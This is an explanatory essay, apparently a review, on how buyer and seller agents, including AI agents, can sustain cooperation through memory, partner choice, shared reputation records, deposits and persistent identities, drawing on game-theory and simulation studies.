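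Leaving defectors also works only if potential partners differ enough in how likely they are to cooperate. If everyone is equally likely to cooperate, a new partner is no more likely to do so than the old one. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026), Russell, Leung and Turrini analysed agents that each gradually adjust one probability of cooperating, which they use with every partner. If agents always stayed with their partners or always switched, the population ended in defection. Out-for-Tat could increase cooperation, but only when agents' probabilities varied enough at the start or came to vary as they learned.

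Surprisingly, the opposite rule, under which pairs stay together only if both defect, gave very similar results. It also sorts agents, by keeping pairs of defectors out of the pool.

### Learning to defect first and cooperate later

All of the Q-learning agents that achieved high cooperation in these studies had some information about how a partner had treated others. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) removed this information in *Defection at First Sight*. Their 20 agents played for the usual points in episodes of 20 rounds. Either partner could leave after each round, and agents knew nothing about a new partner's past. An agent could use one policy for the first round with a partner and another for all later rounds, when it could also consider the partner's last move.

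Within about 100 episodes, the agents learned to defect against strangers. Many stayed after the first round whatever happened. Others left if their partner had cooperated, to avoid retaliation and cheat someone new. After thousands of episodes, the dominant rule became to leave any partner that defected in the second round or later. Agents then began to cooperate from the second round on, and cooperation settled at around 75 percent after 5 million episodes. Although nobody had programmed a trust-building phase into them, most agents had learned to defect once, stay, and then either play tit-for-tat or always cooperate.

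One opening round of defection was enough in the simulations, though by the earlier calculation it shouldn't have been. A cheat that defects in both of its first two rounds and then leaves could earn 1 point and then 5, an average of 3, while a pair that defects once and then cooperates averages 2.9 over 20 rounds. But the calculation assumes that the cheat keeps finding partners who will cooperate in the second round. In the simulations, cooperators stayed together, so the defectors were left with one another. In a market where honest agents often lose their partners by chance, a cheat would meet more of them, and a single opening round would be less safe.

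Russell and colleagues also tried a version in which agents had separate policies for the first round, the second round and all later rounds. Most agents then defected in the first two rounds before cooperating, in line with the theory for these payoffs. But mutual cooperation reached only about 60 percent after 10 million episodes. The extra round of defection can explain only a small part of the drop, since it adds at most one round in 20 for a pair that stays together. The researchers attribute the drop to the larger number of strategies and frequent changes of partner, which made it harder for agents to learn which strategies worked well in the long run.

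Evolution may also produce a longer opening phase than necessary. In the restart model in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics*, each player follows a fixed sequence of moves and repeats the last one indefinitely. With the usual points and very long partnerships, 17 of the 128 possible seven-move sequences are stable. The best of them is two defections followed by cooperation. Populations starting from random mixtures were more likely to settle on sequences with longer opening phases, because a player who cooperates after two rounds is easy to exploit while many others are still defecting.

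### How much memory does this take?

An agent with a trust-building phase must know whether the phase is over and what its partner did last. For a two-round phase, it only has to distinguish the first round, the second round and all later rounds. The agents in *Defection at First Sight* distinguished only seven situations when choosing a move in the version with two policies, and 11 in the version with three. In both versions, they forgot a partner when the partnership ended.

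The number of defectors in the market therefore doesn't affect how much an agent must remember. In Çetin and Bingol's market of 100 players with 10 defectors, cooperators that forgot at random needed about 41 memory entries to do as well as the defectors. With trust-building, an agent needs one entry for each current partner, so an agent with 20 running partnerships needs 20. A larger market requires more entries only if the agent deals with more sellers at once. A defector also gains nothing by changing its name, because the agent treats all strangers the same way.

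The agent must keep these few entries reliably. Russell, Leung and Turrini's restart model includes accidental restarts, in which a pair starts again even though neither player has broken the pattern. These accidents have the same effect as a lower continuation probability. If a pair restarts by accident in 10 percent of rounds, a continuation probability of 0.9 effectively falls to 0.81. With a two-round opening phase, the pair then loses about 34 percent of the gains from cooperation instead of 19 percent. With the usual points, two opening rounds no longer deter cheats if accidental restarts occur in more than about 31 percent of rounds. Above 50 percent, no opening phase would be long enough to deter them, however long the partnership might otherwise last.

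Trust-building also offers no protection in one-off deals. If a buyer orders from each seller only once, the continuation probability is zero, so the seller has no later cooperation to lose. With the usual points, grim trigger needs a continuation probability of at least 0.5, and even a very long opening phase doesn't lower that minimum.

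## Can a shared record replace an agent's own memory?

A shared record can replace most of the memory an agent would otherwise need, and it can deter cheating even in one-off deals, where a trust-building phase doesn't help. But if agents punish cheats by cheating them back, the record has to show who cheated first. Agents also need a reason to believe the reports, and they may still need some memory of their own for that.

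### When the same partners rarely meet twice

Suppose the toner buyer orders 2,000 times a year from sellers it picks at random. There are 5,000 sellers, of whom 100 always cheat, and the buyer never forgets anyone. About 40 of its orders in the first year go to cheats. Its chance of meeting any particular cheat at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^2,000 ≈ 33 percent,

so it meets about 33 different cheats. That leaves only about seven orders in which it meets a cheat it already knows, and even a perfect memory can't block the other 33. The buyer would need about 21 months to get to know half of the cheats.

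Now suppose several such buyers pool their records. These figures are an illustration, not results from a published study, and they assume that every report is true and reaches everyone at once:

| Buyers sharing a record | Meetings with cheats in the first year | Meetings with cheats nobody has reported | Meetings the record can block | Frauds per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33 | 18% | 33 |
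| 10 | 400 | 98 | 75% | 9.8 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 100 | 97.5% | 1 |

Real networks can have even fewer repeat meetings. In *One hop Reputations for Peer to Peer File Sharing Workloads*, Piatek, Isdal and colleagues tracked BitTorrent, a network in which users download files from one another, during August 2007. Of the pairs of users who met while sharing one file, 91.5 percent did not meet over any other file that month, even assuming that users never left a group once they had joined it. But 97 percent of users were linked directly or through one of the 2,000 best-connected users. The researchers therefore proposed that users ask at most one intermediary about a stranger.

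Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved in *Communication and Community Enforcement* that cooperation can be impossible without such exchanges, no matter how well players remember their partners. In their model, players recognise every partner, and each player has a small chance of being a constant defector. If players can expect many rounds in total but very few with any one partner, average payoffs fall towards those of mutual defection.

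Players in this model can send only one bit of information per move, by cooperating or defecting. Keeping track of N players takes on the order of N bits, so warnings sent through moves arrive too late to deter anyone. If partners can talk before they play, they can exchange blocklists, and the number of players who have heard about a fraud can then double every round. The news could reach 5,000 players in as few as 13 rounds, while any given pair of them would meet only once in about 5,000 rounds.

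The messages must be long enough to rate a substantial share of the population individually. Software can handle this easily, since a good-or-bad verdict on each of 5,000 sellers fits into 625 bytes. Someone still has to store the verdicts, but it no longer has to be the agent that was defrauded.

### What shared history did in simulated networks

*Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Feldman, Lai and colleagues, 2004) compared private and shared records in simulations of file sharing. In each round, every player asked one other player for a file and received one request. Players gained 7 points for getting a file and lost 1 point for supplying one, so the average score per round was 6 if everyone cooperated and 0 if nobody did.

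At the start, a third of the players always supplied files, a third never did, and a third followed a rule called Reciprocative. A Reciprocative player divides the number of services another player has given by the number that player has received. The lower this ratio is relative to its own, the less likely it is to help. Players tended to switch to strategies that had scored better.

When Reciprocative players used only their own experience, a population of 60 reached an average score of 3.7, while one of 120 fell to 0.5. Each figure comes from a single run, but the researchers found the same decline when they varied population size more systematically. In larger populations, players met the same partners too rarely for their own experience to guide them.

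Even the 60 players scored well below 6 points, although the defectors had died out. If A asks B for a file twice before B asks A for anything, B's private record lists only A's requests, so B may refuse even though A has been supplying files to everyone else. With a shared record, B could see what A had done for others, and cooperation became nearly complete at every population size. It survived until about 10 percent of players were being replaced each round.

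Private records also worked in large populations if players kept dealing with the same partners. Each player kept short lists of those who had helped it and those it had helped, and sent them its requests. This worked as long as few players left the network. A toner buyer could likewise return to sellers that have delivered before instead of choosing at random, so it would need to remember only a few good ones. It would need a shared record mainly when its usual sellers couldn't supply what it wanted.

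The players in Feldman and colleagues' study recorded services rather than frauds. They couldn't have kept a blocklist, because a player whose request went unanswered couldn't tell who had ignored it. Shopping agents usually know which seller took their money, so they can record either services or frauds.

### How sharing multiplies mistakes

When buyers share records, they also share reports of accidental failures, so they can wrongly block many more honest sellers. Suppose honest sellers in the toner market fail to deliver 5 percent of orders, and buyers refuse any seller with one reported failure. A buyer that relies on its own experience will wrongly block about 2 percent of honest sellers in a year. A pool of 100 buyers places about 40 orders with each seller in that time. An honest seller has an 87 percent chance of failing at least one of those orders, so by the end of the year the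 pool would have blocked most honest sellers along with the cheats.

The pool can avoid this by counting each seller's orders and failures. If it waits for ten orders and then refuses sellers that have failed at least half the time, it will exclude fewer than one honest seller in 10,000. Each cheat can now defraud ten buyers instead of one, so the average buyer suffers ten frauds a year, still far fewer than the 33 it would suffer alone.

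Agents that collect opinions from acquaintances have a similar problem. In some of Cinar and Bingol's simulations, cooperators could ask the players they remembered about any partner they didn't know. Some cooperators believed the best report they got, some believed the worst, and some took the average.

Cooperators that didn't ask for reports overtook the defectors once they could remember about 30 partners. Those that averaged the reports, or believed the worst one, needed to remember about 25, and those that believed the best one needed about 35. When cooperators could remember only about 20 partners, all three groups that asked for reports did worse than those that didn't.

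The cause is the same as for Görkem and Bingol's high error rates. Players forgot cooperators first, so they had hardly any good reports to pass on, and even cooperators that believed the best report refused to play. With more memory, players also remembered some cooperators and could recommend them.

A calculation suggests why averaging reports gave the best results overall. Suppose ten acquaintances have each dealt once with an honest seller that fails 10 percent of the time. The chance that at least one had a bad experience is 65 percent, and one bad report is enough to turn away a buyer that believes the worst. A buyer that averages the reports would need about half of them to be bad, and the chance of that is only about 0.2 percent. In the simulations, cooperators that averaged reports judged strangers almost perfectly once they could remember about 40 partners, whereas those that believed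 the worst were right a little under 80 percent of the time.

### Why "defected" can be ambiguous

Suppose a buyer with a history of reversing payments orders toner, and the seller sends it an empty box. The seller's record now shows a defection. An honest buyer who sees only that record can't tell whether the seller is a cheat or has punished one. If the honest buyer cheats the seller in response, its own record will show a defection too, and its next partner may punish it. The Q-learning agents in the partner-choice experiments described earlier had this problem when others avoided them for retaliating.

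Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, worked out when such records can sustain cooperation. In their model, players meet at random in a very large population and know nothing about each other except their records. A first-order record contains only a player's own past moves, while a second-order record also contains what its partners did to it in the same rounds.

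Suppose a recorded defection lowers a player's future earnings by X points. X doesn't depend on whom the player defected against, because a first-order record doesn't say. To cooperate with a partner who is about to cooperate, the player must lose more from the mark than it gains by cheating, so X must be greater than T − R. To punish a partner who is about to defect, it must lose less from the mark than it would by letting itself be cheated, so X must be smaller than P − S. Both are possible only if

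T − R < P − S.

In other words, defecting must be more tempting against a defector than against a cooperator. With the usual points, T − R is 2 and P − S is 1, so X would have to be more than 2 and less than 1. Players then have no reason to treat good and bad records differently, and a bad record is no deterrent. Clark and colleagues proved that whenever T − R is at least as large as P − S, the only strict equilibrium is for everyone always to defect. (In a strict equilibrium, each player would do worse by choosing any other move.)

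For the usual payoffs, the result extends to every equilibrium in which players don't randomise. Satoru Takahashi constructed cooperative equilibria for these payoffs in which players are indifferent between cooperating and defecting. But as Sugaya and Wolitzky recount, Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin showed that cooperation is impossible with these payoffs once the population includes some committed defectors. An agent that needs protection from defectors therefore can't rely on Takahashi's equilibria.

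Even when T − R is smaller than P − S, first-order records don't always work. The next table applies Clark and colleagues' conditions to several sets of payoffs. Clark and colleagues assume that agents live a long time, that recording errors are rare, and that two partners never settle for one stable outcome when another would be better for both.

| T, R, P, S | Gain from defecting against a cooperator | Gain from defecting against a defector | Cooperation with first-order records |
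|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | None |
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 4, 3, 1, −1 | 1 | 2 | Can be nearly complete |
| 5, 3, 1, −2 | 2 | 3 | None |
| 5, 3, 1, −4 | 2 | 5 | Can be nearly complete |

If T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, first-order records can sustain any cooperation only if a cheated cooperator loses more than 3 points. If T is 4, any loss is enough. The requirement is stricter at T = 5 because cooperation then depends on some players cooperating with everyone, even partners they know will defect. These players have so many recorded defections that one more would end their good standing, so they accept being cheated to avoid another. This keeps more players in good standing.

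A simple count of defections sustains less cooperation if players can never recover from a bad record. *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) studies players who stay in good standing until their count reaches a limit; others then treat them as defectors for life. If a player gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, this rule can't sustain cooperation, however low the cheated player's payoff. If defecting against a cooperator instead yields 4 and the cheated player gets −3, the rule can sustain cooperation, but at most about two thirds of players cooperate when lives are long and errors rare.

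### Recording the partner's move, or refusing

Second-order records solve the problem by also showing what the other player did in each interaction. Players can then treat defecting against a cooperator as an offence and defecting against a defector as justified punishment. Clark and colleagues proved that such records can support nearly complete cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma, again if lives are long and errors rare. The records don't have to show how that other player had treated its own earlier partners.

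In one of their constructions, a player stays in good standing only if it and its partner made the same move in every recorded round. Players in good standing cooperate with one another and defect against everyone else. This rule also punishes victims, because a player who cooperates with a defector loses its standing. Sugaya and Wolitzky suggest a milder rule for blocklists, listing only players who defected while their partner cooperated.

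Clark and colleagues count eBay and Amazon Marketplace as first-order systems because users can't see how their partner's earlier partners behaved. But Airbnb users can look up what a partner wrote about earlier partners, which is a form of second-order information.

First-order records are enough if players can also decline a game, and both sides then get less than they would from mutual cooperation. Honest players can avoid partners with bad records instead of defecting against them, so only cheats need to have defections on their records. Clark and colleagues showed that this makes cooperation possible even with payoffs for which first-order records otherwise fail. With the usual points, for example, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, so nobody gains by refusing a cooperator if refusal gives them 0 or 2. The toner seller should therefore decline the dishonest buyer's order instead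 of sending an empty box. But if the marketplace counts declined orders against sellers just as it counts frauds, the record becomes ambiguous again.

The ambiguity also disappears if only one side can cheat. If buyers pay in advance and can't reverse the payment, a seller has no dishonest buyers to punish, so a failure to deliver must be either fraud or an accident. Clark and colleagues note that simple records can always sustain full cooperation in such markets if buyers trade only with sellers whose count of failures is below a limit. Ordinary seller ratings may therefore work better than the prisoner's dilemma suggests, at least if the reports are true.

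### False praise and false complaints

Feldman and colleagues tested what happens when defectors lie for one another. Whenever two colluding defectors met, they reported 100 services that never took place. Shared history had worked at every population size when everyone was honest, but these false reports made it fail at all of them, because Reciprocative players trusted the colluders' excellent records. Players that relied on private history still cooperated in small populations.

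The researchers responded by letting each player weigh reports by its own experience. Suppose Bob has given the toner buyer two services, and Bob says that a certain seller has given him five. The buyer credits the seller with only two, because Bob's report can count for no more than the services he has given the buyer. If Bob lies and says 100, the seller still gets credit for two. When reports reach the buyer through several people, it calculates the maximum flow, which is the most credit that could reach it through all of them when each link is limited by the services given.

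Colluders who have never helped anyone outside their group gain no credit with honest players by praising one another. In the simulations, players who used this method kept cooperating when a third of the population colluded. The full calculation is slow in a large network, so the researchers limited how much of the network a player could examine. Cooperation then declined as the population grew, but it survived in larger populations than it did with private history alone.

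A buyer that uses this method can forget most sellers, but it must remember who has helped it. Otherwise it cannot give any stranger credit. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, instead describes a system that gives each user one trust score, the same for everybody, which a newcomer could use at once. But Feldman and colleagues argue that collusion can defeat any strategy in which everyone agrees on a player's reputation. *Robust Incentives via Multi-level Tit-for-tat*, by Lian, Yu and colleagues, combines EigenTrust with tit-for-tat. In simulations with data from Maze, a real file-sharing network, the combined system favoured well-behaved users and punished colluders.

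Maximum flow is vulnerable to what Feldman and colleagues call a mole, which gives honest players real services, then uses the credit it has earned to recommend cheats. If Bob were a mole, the buyer in the example would misplace at most two services' worth of credit through him, and he would have to provide more services to pass on more. Since the mole does the work while the cheats it recommends get the benefits, it has a reason to give up. If one owner controlled both the mole and the cheats, however, it would weigh the mole's work against the cheats' combined gains.

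Players may also lie to damage someone else. A buyer could deny having received its toner, or a seller could claim to have sent toner that it didn't. If the other side reports truthfully, the two reports contradict each other. Feldman and colleagues let each player believe whichever side is closer to it in the network of past services and ignore the dispute if both are equally close. A liar can then hurt only players who are further away than it is, and only as much as its own past services allow. For networks that share storage space, Ngan, Wallach and Druschel instead propose making users publish records that others can audit. This can give users an economic incentive to report truthfully, and in simulations the audits added little communication.

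Even an accurate record can mislead if it is old. Feldman and colleagues simulated "traitors", players that earn a good reputation and then start to defect. With a permanent record, cooperation thrived for about 600 rounds until one cooperator turned traitor. Others saw its success and copied it, and cooperation eventually collapsed. When players kept only recent history, cooperation stayed high.

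The Reciprocative rule shows why the permanent record was so easy to exploit. A player that has given and received 600 services has a ratio of 1, and it can take another 600 without giving any before its ratio falls to one half. If the record covers only the last 20 rounds, the ratio falls that far after about ten rounds of taking without giving. The recent record contains much less information but better predicts what the player will do next. Neither record would stop a traitor that returned under a new name.

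### Why a victim might stay silent

Clark and colleagues suggest that players have no reason to lie about a partner if their report doesn't affect their own record. But Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, found that victims may prefer to hide what happened to them. In their model, players can conceal past dealings but can't invent any.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol all trade with one another, and each chooses how much effort to put in. More effort benefits the partner but makes cheating more tempting. With one choice of the model's parameters, two traders who rely only on each other can sustain 1 unit of effort each. If victims always report cheating and the other two traders permanently exclude the cheater, all three can sustain 1.25 units each.

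Suppose Ann now cheats Bob. If Bob tells Carol, they both exclude Ann and continue with each other at 1 unit, which is worth 2 points to Bob, counting future rounds. If he says nothing, Carol still puts in 1.25 units, and Bob can cheat her for about 2.8 points. He has already lost Ann as a partner, so he has less to lose by being excluded himself. Carol can foresee this, so she has no reason to trust Bob with 1.25 units. Ali and Miller proved that, for this reason, permanent exclusion achieves no more cooperation than pairs of traders could achieve on their own.

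Forgiveness can restore the incentive to report. If Ann will eventually be allowed back, Bob can expect to trade with her again, and he would lose that future trade by cheating Carol. With at least four traders who are patient enough, temporary exclusion does better than permanent exclusion. Sugaya and Wolitzky also found a way to make honest reporting worthwhile in large populations, by making a reporter's future earnings independent of whether the player it reports is punished. But this requires far more complicated strategies than exchanging blocklists.

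A public log can solve the problem more simply. If traders must register each meeting with a time stamp before they deal, Carol will know that Bob met Ann. If Bob shows no evidence of what happened, she can assume the worst. Permanent exclusion works again, provided traders can prove how each side behaved. If they can prove only that they met, Ann and Bob would both rather say the deal went well, even if it didn't.

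## What if an excluded defector returns under a new name?

If a cheat can change its name without penalty, a list of known cheats protects nobody, no matter how much history an agent or a shared log can store. Honest agents can still protect themselves by remembering good partners and treating strangers worse, but this also penalizes honest newcomers. Limiting each person or company to one permanent name would prevent most of this harm. With AI agents, it is harder to decide what such a name should belong to, because one model can run as a very large number of copies.

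### Why a list of cheats stops working

Suppose the toner market has 90 honest sellers and 10 cheats. Each year nine honest sellers leave and nine new ones arrive, while each cheat takes a new name every month. Buyers see 129 new names in a year, and 120 of them, or 93 percent, belong to cheats, even though cheats are only a tenth of sellers. A buyer that blocks every cheat could end the year with well over a hundred names on its blocklist, almost none of which will appear again.

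In Çetin and Bingol's market of 100 players, cooperators earn less than defectors if the defectors change their names after every game, because cooperators can't use their memory of past games to recognize them.

A list of honest sellers stays useful because an honest seller has no reason to give up a name with a good record. The hard part is deciding how to treat sellers with no record.

### What newcomers must pay

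Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much cooperation is possible when players can change their names at will. In their model, a large population plays a prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, a share α of the players leave for good, and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but a player can take a new name at any time and become indistinguishable from a newcomer. Players occasionally make mistakes.

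If names are permanent, a simple rule works. Players cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous round, which requires a record of only one bit per player. When 1 percent of moves are mistakes, players average at least 0.98 points per round.

If players can change names freely, a player can cheat, take a new name and be treated as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick therefore make newcomers "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets an established player in good standing, the newcomer cooperates, but the established player defects in rounds chosen by a public random signal. Otherwise, players in good standing cooperate.

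How often must they charge these dues? A cheat gains 1 point now. If it is still in the market next round, which has probability 1 − α, it must play as a newcomer. In a round with dues, that costs it 2 points if it meets an established player, who now cheats it instead of cooperating. If it meets a newcomer, it loses only the 1 point it could have gained by charging dues itself. When the population is large and mistakes are rare, the share q of rounds with dues must satisfy

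(1 − α) × q × (2(1 − α) + α) = 1.

If players stay for ten rounds on average, q is 58 percent, and dues reduce the average payoff by about 5 percent. If they stay for 100 rounds, q is 51 percent, and the loss is only 0.5 percent. Either way, players lose about half a point each, on average, over their stay. With these dues, a player that cheats under a new name in every round averages exactly as much as an honest one.

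Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better than one with dues, where newcomers accept being cheated by established players. Established players must earn enough more than newcomers that nobody wants to cheat and start again, and dues create this gap with the smallest total loss. When an established player cheats a newcomer, the pair earns 1 point less than if both had cooperated, and the established player ends up 3 points ahead. If both defected, they would earn 2 points less and neither would be ahead. Friedman and Resnick therefore consider dues more efficient than starting with low stakes, at least when newcomers can deal with established players.

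Even if newcomers had to pay only when somebody had recently cheated, they would nearly always have to pay in a large group, because mistaken defections would count as cheating. If each player makes mistakes 1 percent of the time, 100 players get through a round without a mistaken defection about 37 percent of the time, but 1,000 players do so in only about one round in 23,000.

In practice, dues are usually milder than open fraud. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who accept lower prices until they have a reputation, and card traders who must send their card first when they deal with someone better known. The problem persists in open networks where an identity is just a cryptographic key. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) notes that identities in such networks are essentially free, so newcomers must pay dues.

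### Names that people can get only once

Friedman and Resnick prefer a system in which an intermediary checks applicants' identities and issues each person at most one identifier per market. Players can still use ordinary names, but others defect against anyone who does, so honest players choose the issued identifier. The simple rule for permanent names then works again, without penalizing newcomers.

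The identifier doesn't have to reveal who owns it. Friedman and Resnick compare their method to a letter sealed in an envelope with carbon paper. The applicant writes a new name on the letter and seals it. The intermediary checks that the applicant hasn't had a name signed before, then signs the outside of the envelope. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter, so the applicant can prove that the name is valid even though the intermediary never saw it. Encryption can do the same electronically.

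Someone could still get extra identifiers by using other people's identities. How much of the market each identifier covers also matters. If one identifier covers all online auctions, a fraud in one auction stays on the seller's record in the others, but so does everything else the seller has done. A separate identifier for each type of product gives more privacy but less protection.

### When cheats can delete single entries

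A seller that changes its name loses its good record along with the bad one, so it would be better off deleting only the complaints. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information*, studied records that show only a player's own moves. They proved that if players can erase new entries from their records, the only strict equilibrium is for everyone always to defect.

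If players can erase entries from their records, even the best record doesn't earn good treatment in a strict equilibrium of this kind, so nobody has a reason to work for it. A player with that record can defect, erase the entry and keep the record, so everyone who has it will defect. Players who cooperate only with some partners choose those who will cooperate in return, so they won't cooperate with anyone who has that record.

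Deleting entries is therefore more harmful than changing names. A seller with 200 good deliveries that cheats once can escape the complaint by changing its name, but it then loses credit for those deliveries. Deleting the complaint would let it keep that credit.

*Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2025) found that some cooperation is possible even when players can delete entries from their records, provided the equilibrium need not be strict. Players must be patient enough and stay neither too briefly nor too long, and defecting must be more tempting against a cooperator than against a defector, as it is with the usual points. Players who stay very long almost never cooperate. They can always delete the latest entry, so their prospects never get worse, and they cooperate only if doing so improves those prospects. Prospects can improve noticeably only a limited number of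 times, after which a player has nothing left to gain by cooperating and defects.

Sellers can get a complaint deleted without access to the database by putting pressure on whoever wrote it. An earlier version of the paper by Pei (2024) cites research in which only 0.07 percent of eBay reviews were negative, although a survey found many more dissatisfied buyers. It also cites research finding that sellers' bribes and harassment had biased online ratings. Sellers can't delete a buyer's own notes this way, but those notes, like any other record, are useless against a seller with a new name.

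### How to treat strangers

A buyer that can't recognise returning cheats has to choose how to treat every seller it doesn't know. These are the main policies:

| Policy | What the buyer must remember | Returning cheat | Honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all strangers | Nothing, since a list of cheats doesn't help | Cheats again under each name | Trades normally at once |
| Refuse all strangers | Every honest seller it wants to use again | Gets no orders | Gets no orders |
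| Start small | How far it has got with each current seller, and that seller's last delivery | Gains too little to make cheating worthwhile | Earns less at first |
| Demand a deposit | Nothing, if someone else holds the money and judges disputes | Loses the deposit | Must have money to put down |
| Adapt to recent strangers | How recent first orders turned out | Finds fewer buyers as frauds increase | Also finds fewer buyers as frauds increase |

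A buyer that refuses all strangers gradually runs out of sellers. If a tenth of its sellers leave the market each year, fewer than half remain after seven years. Starting small with strangers avoids this and, like the trust-building phases described earlier, works the same way whatever name a seller uses.

Charging a fee for each new name can replace some of this caution. Honest players can then trust newcomers, because a cheat has to pay again each time it returns. But a fee that deters rich players from cheating may keep poor ones out. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, players stay for ten rounds on average, and a rich player cares only a hundredth as much about money as a poor one. The fee would have to be about 111 to stop the rich player from cheating, but a poor player would not join at that fee because it can expect to earn at most 10 points from the market.

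Honest sellers get their deposits back, so a deposit can be larger than a fee without driving them away. With the usual points, a seller gains 2 points by cheating a cooperator instead of dealing honestly. A deposit worth 2 points is enough if every fraud is proved, but it must be worth 4 if only half are. Each open order also needs its own deposit. Otherwise, a seller could put down one deposit, take 50 payments before the first complaint arrives, and disappear. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) identifies conditions under which reputation alone cannot keep agents honest in markets without persistent identities, and shows how financial penalties can change their incentives. Unlike fees, deposits need an authority that everyone trusts to decide who cheated.

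A buyer that adapts to how strangers have recently behaved needs very little memory. If it loses as much from a fraud as it gains from an honest delivery, it should accept strangers as long as at least half of them deliver. It can estimate that share by recording whether each of its last 20 first orders from strangers was delivered, which takes 20 bits. In the file-sharing simulations described earlier, a policy of this kind left players with little incentive to change their names.

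In the toner market with 129 new names, however, an adaptive buyer would soon refuse every stranger, including the nine honest ones. It would then stop learning whether strangers had become more honest, so it needs to place an occasional trial order or use other buyers' reports.

### Which agent is the same counterparty?

Suppose an AI agent has cheated the toner buyer, who wants to avoid it in future. The agent was a running copy of a model, logged in to a seller's account. A hosting firm operated it for a company, the legal person that received the money. The buyer could block any of these.

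Say the company has three seller accounts, its host also runs agents for 300 honest sellers, and 2,000 honest sellers use the same model. These are the results of blocking at each level:

| What the buyer blocks | How the cheat can return | Honest sellers turned away |
|---|---|---|
| The running copy | Starts another copy | 0 |
| The account | Uses one of its other accounts | 0 |
| The company | The owner registers a new company | 0 |
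| The hosting firm | Moves to another host | 300 |
| The model | Switches to another model | 2,000 |

Blocking only the copy or the account lets the defector return under a new one, while blocking the host or the model also excludes agents that have not defected. The company is the best target here, because registering a new one takes time and money. But the buyer may not know which company is behind an account, and blocking a company also cuts the buyer off from any honest businesses it runs.

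Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose identifiers for instances, where an instance is roughly one user's chat session with a system. Each identifier could carry or link to information such as past incidents involving that instance, its user or the whole system. User accounts can't distinguish between one user's agents, and the access keys that services issue don't identify an agent across services. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an internet address may not reliably identify an agent either.

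An instance identifier alone is about as easy to replace as a pseudonym, since a user can get a new one by opening a new chat. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest linking each instance to those it came from. If an agent creates ten others to make scam calls, investigators could trace all ten back to it. A reloaded session would keep its old identifier. But a user can avoid the link by copying the old conversation into a new session by hand, and people who run models on their own computers may have no company to issue identifiers.

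Better cryptography can stop a cheat from stealing an honest seller's name, but it may not stop the cheat from getting a new one. In the system described in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), an agent proves its identity with a digital signature that a rival can't forge. The rival can still register a valid identity of its own.

*When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) tested attacks on a pool that assigns tasks to agents partly according to their record at related skills. An agent that dropped a bad history and returned under a new identity still won tasks it was not competent to do, after only eight episodes of building a record at another skill.

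Identifiers are harder to replace if they are tied to a person or company. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes giving each AI agent a persistent identifier and a designated human owner who is accountable for it. Friedman and Resnick's once-only names would also have to belong to owners to work for AI agents, because an owner can copy an agent any number of times.

The right level to block also depends on why the agent cheated. Chan and colleagues point out that copies of the same system can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions, an attacker hijacked one, or something malfunctioned. If the company told its agent to send empty boxes, the buyer should avoid the company. If an attacker had taken over the agent, the company may be a victim too, and the buyer need only avoid that copy until someone fixes it. A flaw in one version of the model could affect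 every seller that uses it.

A buyer can rarely tell from a single fraud which of these happened, so it should record the copy, account, company, host and model version for each order, as far as it can find them out. If ten unrelated companies using the same model version each committed a fraud, and other versions with as many orders had fewer frauds, that would suggest a flaw in the version. Ten frauds by one company using several models would suggest that the company was responsible.

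### Judging agents by their group

A buyer that can't identify individual sellers may judge them by whatever features it can see. Economists call this statistical discrimination when the buyer uses a feature to predict behaviour rather than disliking the feature itself. Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, studied how this discrimination develops in agents that learn by trial and error.

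The agents chose partners for a series of boat races. A boat needed two agents paddling properly to cross the river quickly, and a partner who flailed slowed it down. Each agent was purple or teal and wore a unique badge that stayed the same throughout a series. A learner could therefore choose partners by colour or by remembering how the wearer of each badge had behaved.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues trained each learner in a community of 20 other agents. They had already trained half of these agents to paddle (the cooperators) and half to flail (the defectors), and had then stopped their learning. In some communities, colour was unrelated to behaviour, while in the most biased ones all cooperators had the same colour. The researchers then tested every learner among new partners whose colour was unrelated to their behaviour.

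They measured each learner's choices with an index. Learners that always chose by colour would score between about 28 and 48, and those that always chose by behaviour between about −48 and −28. These were the average scores:

| | First of 2 races | Last of 2 races | First of 8 races | Last of 8 races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learners without memory | 17.8 | 21.4 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| Learners with memory | 17.8 | 14.1 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

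Only learners with memory came to rely less on colour by the last race. Learners also relied less on colour when they had trained in longer series or in less biased communities. But even in series of eight races, long enough to try all five possible partners, learners with memory were still far from choosing partners by behaviour.

This failure lost agents many points, according to the researchers' payoff formulas. Suppose half of the partners an agent picks by colour are cooperators, mutual cooperation earns 3 points, and a cooperator whose partner defects earns nothing. Over eight races, an agent that picks by colour and never drops a partner averages 12 points. One that picks by colour but leaves defectors averages 21, and one that also watches everyone else's races averages 22.5.

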